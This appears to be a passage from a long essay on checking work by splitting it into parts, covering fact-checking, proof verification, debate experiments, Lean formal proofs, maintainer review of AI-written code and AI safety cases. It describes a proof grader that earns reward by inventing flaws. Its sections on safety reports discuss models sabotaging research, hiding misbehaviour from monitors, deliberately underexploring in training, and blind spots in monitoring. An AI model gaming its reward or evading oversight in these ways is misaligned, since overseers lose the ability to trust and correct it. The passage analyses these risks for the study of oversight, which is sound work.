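The type of mistake in the leaves also mattered. A second, smaller model was considerably worse than Qwen3-14B at judging subclaims, but its verdicts led to almost the same final score (0.584 against 0.596) when each subclaim had its own evidence. It marked 35% of the subclaims "unverified", compared with Qwen's 16%, and an "unverified" verdict misleads the aggregator less than a wrong one. The leaf error rate used in the calculations about chains therefore doesn't by itself determine how reliable the final verdict is.

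### Putting the context back

A swimmer and a footballer are both named Dick Hanley. Suppose a biography of the footballer says he won a swimming race. A checker that sees only "Dick Hanley won a swimming race" may find an article about the swimmer and accept the claim.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, tested this kind of context loss on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it also relied on evidence about the right person. With bare atomic facts, the checker was right 68.7% of the time. When a model first decided whether a name was ambiguous and, if so, added a detail such as the person's profession, accuracy rose to 74.7%. On unsupported claims it rose from 22.4% to 38.8%, so the checker still accepted most of them.

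Adding too much context to a claim can cause errors. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might be rewritten as "The compilation album 'Blackpink in Your Area' was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker may reject the claim even though the date is correct. Gunjal and Durrett found such overloaded claims in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the rewriting method. A biography contains dozens of facts, so even the lower rate can affect many biographies.

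*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) avoids this problem by giving the checker the subclaim and its context separately, so that it is clear which part to verify. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news answers, supplies the user's question, the full answer and the date along with each claim. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, keeps sentences whole and lets the checker consult the report, because automatic splits are too unreliable. These checks are only partly local, because the checker judges one part at a time but has to read much more than that part.

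Returning to the full claim at the end can also recover some of the accuracy lost by splitting it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had small models look for evidence on each. On one set of short claims, splitting reduced Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model compared the evidence with the full claim again before its verdict, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten cases in which splitting reduced accuracy, this extra step recovered 53% of the loss.

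One of the errors they describe resembles the three backup jobs, which fitted together in pairs but not as a whole. One article may confirm that a minister visited Paris, and another, about a different event, that the minister gave a speech in May. Neither confirms that the minister gave a speech in Paris in May.

On a harder set of claims, splitting made a Llama model less accurate but improved the evidence it cited. When the model judged each claim whole, it was right 67.4% of the time, but the evidence it cited implied only 29.7% of the claims it accepted. With splitting, accuracy fell to 51.4%, but the share of accepted claims with adequate evidence rose to 72.5%. That share may matter more than accuracy to a person who wants to check the model's verdict.

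None of these methods guarantees an exact decomposition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that ensures splitting a claim into atomic facts preserves its truth. Even true parts can mislead together, because readers draw conclusions that no part states, and individually harmless parts can form a harmful whole.

### Finding the first wrong step in a proof

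Each step in a mathematical solution usually depends on earlier ones. Suppose a solution claims in step 2 that 7 × 8 = 54, then adds 6 in step 3 and gets 60. Step 3 follows from step 2, but its result is wrong, so it's debatable whether step 3 counts as an error. *ProcessBench* (2024) avoids this question by having models identify only the earliest wrong step, or confirm that there is none. Human experts labelled its 3,400 solutions.

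A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. A model that accepts everything scores 0, and one that is right on 50% of the flawed solutions and 90% of the correct ones scores 64%. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models trained to rate steps often did worse in the original tests than general models asked to criticise each step. Good training data for step ratings is hard to get. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly, and the best model had been trained on large amounts of labelled steps.

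Full proofs are harder to check than calculations. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had AI models check olympiad proofs under three sets of instructions and compared the models' verdicts with expert grades. Strict step-by-step instructions gave the worst results and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. Under them, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that the models objected to steps that were justified elsewhere in the proof.

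Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had more success by rewriting the proof before checking it. A language model divides the proof into modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it relies on are correct. A last step separates the serious reported problems from the others.

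In one proof, an earlier lemma established that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker of the later lemma caught the error because it had the exact wording of the earlier conclusion.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with having the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the whole proof. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular one raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the modular method also found considerably more of the errors. Research papers are long, but the modules stay about the same size regardless of the proof's length. Dividing the proof isn't a local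 task, though, because a model has to read all of it. The model may also change the proof's meaning as it divides it, so a further pass compares the modules with the original.

### Checking the criticism

A model checking a proof may report an error that isn't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek encountered this problem when it trained a model to grade proofs. Experts had graded a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The model received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's grade and s′ is the model's. It could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right grade and inventing a flaw to justify it.

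DeepSeek's remedy was a second check called *meta-verification*. A second model reads the proof and the grader's criticism, and decides whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. It then scores the quality of the criticism. DeepSeek multiplies the grader's reward by this score, so an invented flaw can reduce the reward to zero. The average score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades remained as accurate as before. But the higher scores are weak evidence that the criticism improved, because the grader was trained to satisfy the same model that assigned them.

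The two checks could also replace human graders. For each new proof, the system collected many criticisms and had the second model examine each one several times. If the second model upheld enough of the criticisms that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it upheld none of the reported flaws, the proof received full marks. The system discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training it needed no human grades, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with experts' grades.

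Shao and colleagues then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. Experts judged that the model had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human participant had scored 90. These results show that training a model against a grader that has itself been checked can work, although later AI systems have gone far beyond competition problems.

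Like debate, the method relies on the idea that examining a specific objection is easier than finding one, and it has the same weakness. If a proof has a flaw that isn't pointed out in any of the criticisms, there is no objection to confirm, and the proof receives full marks.

### Checklists and whole-answer grades

A checklist can split a judgment by criteria instead of by passages. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared several ways for a model to grade an answer against a reference text. The model could apply one rubric to the whole answer, check the answer claim by claim, check whether the answer covered each claim in the reference, or do both claim checks.

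In one test, half the answers were complete and the rest contained only half of the reference's content. In another, half were correct and the rest repeated common misconceptions. The table gives the share of correct grades for two judges.

| What the judge splits | Incomplete answers, Opus 4.6 | Incomplete answers, GPT-4.1 | Misconceptions, Opus 4.6 | Misconceptions, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
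| Nothing (one rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Splitting the answer worked well for finding false claims but poorly for finding omissions. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, because every claim in them was correct. To notice an omission, the judge needs a separate list of what the answer should contain. Here the reference supplied that list, but a reviewer of new software usually has no reference.

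Zhang also graded 60 answers by hand and was more lenient about omissions. Splitting the answer did slightly better than the single rubric for every judge when measured against those grades. Sixty answers graded by one person are little evidence, but the reversal shows that the better method depends on whether an omission counts as an error.

Naik and colleagues found a checklist that came closer to expert grades on olympiad proofs. They first examined how a small model overlooked errors. It sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning, or filled in a missing argument without saying so and then accepted the proof. One remedy was to tell the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. The model found 108 of 140 errors with the strictest single instruction and all but three with a set of twelve. However, such instructions also made it reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

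The final method makes twelve calls, some with general instructions and others that each focus on one kind of problem, such as misused theorems. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve. On one set of proofs, this raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Because every call includes the whole proof, no context is lost, but the method can't help with work too large for one reader.

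### Debates in front of a model judge

Most debate experiments use *sandwiching*, in which a judge who doesn't know the answer hears from more capable debaters, and the experimenters compare the verdict with an expert's answer. In studies from 2023 and 2024, people or AI models judged answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which reviews this work, judges were more accurate with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

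Debate's advantage was smaller in mathematics, programming and logic, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In the story debates, a debater can win by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen, but a quotation rarely settles a mathematical problem. The comparison can also favour debate unfairly, because an adviser made to defend an answer it doesn't believe may argue badly. The 2026 study therefore addresses a narrower question than the theorems do, namely whether a critic helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones in fields where the answers can be verified. It concludes that debate does help weak judges.

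*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with an attempt to settle the disagreement step by step. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The stronger judges could probably learn from the conflict itself, while the weakest found a step-by-step resolution easier to follow. With a second pair of advisers, the judge's ability made no significant difference. Agreement between advisers is also less reassuring if they share mistakes, as models often do.

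*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that a weak model may also be a poor substitute for a human judge.

None of these studies appears to test for obfuscated arguments or measure the sensitivity ρ. They measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict, mostly on questions where the honest side can point to the decisive evidence. A test for obfuscation would need arguments with a flaw that the experimenters know but the debaters can't find. For example, the experimenters could multiply two primes to make a large number, then use the claim that it has no factors in any of ten ranges. To measure ρ, they would also have to record how each claim splits and which aggregator combines the answers. Free-form debates specify neither.

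## Cases from practice in mathematics, software and safety reports

The experimenters in these studies knew the right answers, so they could score every verdict. Someone deciding whether to accept a new proof, a software change or an AI system has no known answer to compare against. Mathematical proofs and some questions about software can be split into steps that a program checks one at a time. The claim that an AI system is safe enough to use is much harder to split cleanly, because experts disagree about the parts.

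### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks whether a proof is valid. Suppose the kernel has already accepted a proof of theorem T, "for every whole number n, if n is even, then n × n is even", and a proof F that 6 is even. Someone can then write "T 6 F" as a proof that 6 × 6 is even. The kernel checks that 6 is a whole number and that F proves 6 is even, as T requires. If F instead proved that 8 is even, the kernel would reject the step. The kernel doesn't recheck the proof of T, because T's statement lists every condition for using it.

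Every Lean proof reduces to a few kinds of steps like this one, some of which include a calculation, so the decomposition is exact. If a theorem about the shop's login code holds only for times in seconds, its statement includes that condition, and the kernel rejects any use of the theorem without a proof of the condition. By contrast, the AI models that checked ordinary written proofs sometimes had to guess what an earlier passage had established.

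It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model can safely hallucinate when writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People only need to trust the checker, which is short enough to examine thoroughly.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person over six months to read at one line per second without a break. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*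 (2026), they list four criteria that it met:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Several independent checkers accept the raw proof.

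Only the first criterion requires a person to judge mathematics. For the fourth, the communities used checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers read only the exported proof steps, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in a separate check at the University of Waterloo, a second kernel went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors. A person who made one independent mistake per million judgments would have a 23% chance of getting all of these right. The kernel applies the same short list of rules every time, so its reliability depends on those rules rather than on a million separate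 judgments. Rubinstein also confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is necessary because a proof could otherwise assume its own conclusion as an extra axiom.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that they had written with Claude. Six kernels accepted it. Its theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again.

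People still don't fully understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page working draft, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. The local checks establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why.

### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a meaningless value at 1, where it is ordinarily infinite. For the same reason, Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0. Someone can therefore prove in Lean that 1/x = 0 has a solution, which is false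 in ordinary mathematics.

The statement also depends on the definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their work on that definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have tailored the definition to fit the proof. They had also used the same body of definitions to prove a known theorem of Dirichlet about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

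In a less careful project, *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". In Lean, "sorry" marks a missing proof. Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a line where the zeta function was labelled a "stub", or placeholder, in a comment. A theorem about a placeholder can pass every check without being about the zeta function.

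A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on the statement. The factoring result of October 2026 has a proof of about 35,000 lines and a statement of 13. Rousseau and a co-author simplified the statement until it was easy to audit, and did not read the proof, which Claude had written. The 13 lines still need careful reading. They state that one machine can factor n-bit numbers within C_k · 2^(n/k) steps for every k. A version that allowed a different machine for each k would be weaker but would read almost the same. The statement also gives no value for C_k, so it can't be used to work out how long a particular number would take to factor.

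Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to audit. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. People had already proved the theorem, but Claude still had to find a very detailed split. For the Riemann hypothesis, no proof had existed. These two cases are strong evidence for the finding hypothesis in mathematics.

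### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers often test software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that none remain, because it can't try every possible input. A 64-megabyte input contains over 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers took existing fuzz tests, which check that a program survives many random inputs, and converted them into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that the program survives all inputs up to a certain size. The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so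 they don't depend on trusting the compiler.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian-language site OpenNET, reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proof for one program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library for reading XML files. For comparison, people spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

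The guarantees are precise but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 fuzz tests, about two per library, and to inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. The proofs don't cover code that the tests never reach. A library compiled for another type of processor consists of different instructions, so the proof doesn't carry over automatically.

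A program that never crashes can still give wrong results. The shop's software logs its customers out after 1.8 seconds, but does so without a crash or a memory error, so it could pass a proof of this kind. To rule out that bug, somebody would have to write down how long a login should last. Most software has no published standard to check it against, but the compression method zlib does, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to it.

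### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Most programmers rely on tests instead of proofs. A test is a local check too, since it runs one part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected results. Project maintainers also consider whether a change fits the rest of the code and whether others can understand it.

In 2025, METR compared test results with manual review for code written by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests about 38% of the time. When METR reviewed its code by hand, none of it was ready for a project to adopt, because of problems such as poor documentation and missing tests.

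A larger comparison followed in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing the AI agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so it counted a 34% acceptance rate as 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The corrected acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the share of changes that passed the tests.

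The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. But the reasons for rejection are still relevant. Maintainers rejected some changes because the changes didn't do their main job, which means the tests were incomplete. They rejected others because they broke code elsewhere, which is context loss, or were badly written, which the tests didn't measure. "All tests pass" was therefore not an exact decomposition of "this change is good enough to merge".

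The result for changes made by people is also a problem for the theorems. With judges this inconsistent, a sampling protocol that rejects work after a single mismatch would reject most honest work.

### How a safety case splits a claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. The 2025 sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues applies the format to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate. The claim that the agent will not cause serious harm then depends on four subclaims:

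1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works tolerates some errors.

The aggregator requires all four subclaims to be true. If each is 5% uncertain, the conclusion can be up to 20% uncertain, plus any doubt about whether the four subclaims are enough to establish it.

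None of the four claims is a leaf that a person could settle in a few minutes. A high score doesn't prove the first, because an agent might deliberately avoid trying better strategies during training, so the company also needs a guarantee that the agent explored enough of them. The second depends on theorems about debate and on how well people judge the leaves. To support the third, the company keeps training the agent during use. The fourth is necessary because the second would establish only that the agent is *mostly* honest. One lie in 1,000 answers may do little harm to a project that averages many results, but it could be disastrous if a single answer decides whether to release a dangerous system. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a list of research problems to solve, not as a finished argument.

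AI companies already publish arguments of a similar form about real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section's argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be able to work against the company's oversight unnoticed. The next five cover the chance of stopping harm in time and different kinds of misalignment, including kinds Anthropic has already observed and kinds that might appear only in certain situations. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could arise, and the eighth is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

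The shop's review had no statement like the seventh claim, which lets others challenge whether the split is complete. Such a claim is hard to support, though. Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe, and its evidence that there are no other important ones is mostly that it looked for them.

The claims also depend on each other. Anthropic repeatedly argues that it would have noticed a certain kind of misbehaviour if it had occurred, and that it has noticed none. This argument works only if the first claim is true. If the models can hide what they do, several of the other claims lose their support at once.

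In one subclaim, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that some would happen where the company monitors its models, and that the company would notice at least one and could then respond. The strength of this subclaim depends partly on whether the chances of catching each attempt are independent. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. If monitoring catches either all ten or none, because a single blind spot would hide them all, the chance is 30%.

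### Agreement on the conclusion but not on the reasons

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

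Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader who judges the claim about monitoring therefore lacks information that would change the answer. The reviewers themselves worked only from the internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

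People can agree on the conclusion but disagree on the reasons because the argument contains several lines of defence. In a simplified version, a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, capable of causing the catastrophe and able to get past the safeguards. The risk is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each given the earlier ones, so it is small if any one probability is very small. The figures below are invented.

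| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if "capable" rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Second assessor | 25% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.05% | 10% |

Both assessors would sign the same conclusion today, but their estimates differ by a factor of 25 once a more capable model arrives. A review that records only whether an expert accepts the conclusion would not show this disagreement.

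METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It considered several subclaims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on whether the same model or a weaker one could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in that report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

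In November the disagreement extended to one of the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Bowkis and colleagues had warned of such disagreements, which further splitting may not resolve. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check these leaves.

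A safety report can make it clearer which parts its conclusion depends on most. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) rated, for each possible pathway to harm, how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, its goals and values, the company's ability to detect misbehaviour, and other factors. It found strong reassurance against plans that require long and reliable work without detection, but less against harm from a single action. Reviewers can use such ratings to see which pathways lose their protection when capabilities improve. They could also search informally for sensitive blocks, of the kind used in the theorems about debate, by assuming that one claim is false, checking whether the conclusion still holds, and then repeating this for pairs of claims.

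### Successes without a control group

The Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem don't show how often AI systems find such splits, because mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts. Calculating a success rate from the 123 libraries also requires knowing how many Claude attempted. Libraries that already have fuzz tests may be easier to verify than others.

The months mathematicians spent on Wiles's proof offer at best a rough comparison with work that nobody split so finely, because Claude could build on decades of later work. METR's study of software changes is more informative because each change received both a test result and a maintainer's verdict, and changes written by people provided a baseline.

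Safety reports are the hardest to evaluate from their outcomes. For the more capable model, the chance of no catastrophe is 99.6% if the first assessor in the table is right and 90% if the second is right. An outcome without a catastrophe therefore favours the first assessor by only about 1.1 to 1. Ten such models in a row without a catastrophe would favour the first assessor by less than 3 to 1, if the risks are independent. Researchers could learn more from a controlled trial in which they plant a false claim in a safety report, then compare how often reviewers find it when they see the whole argument and when each sees only one part.
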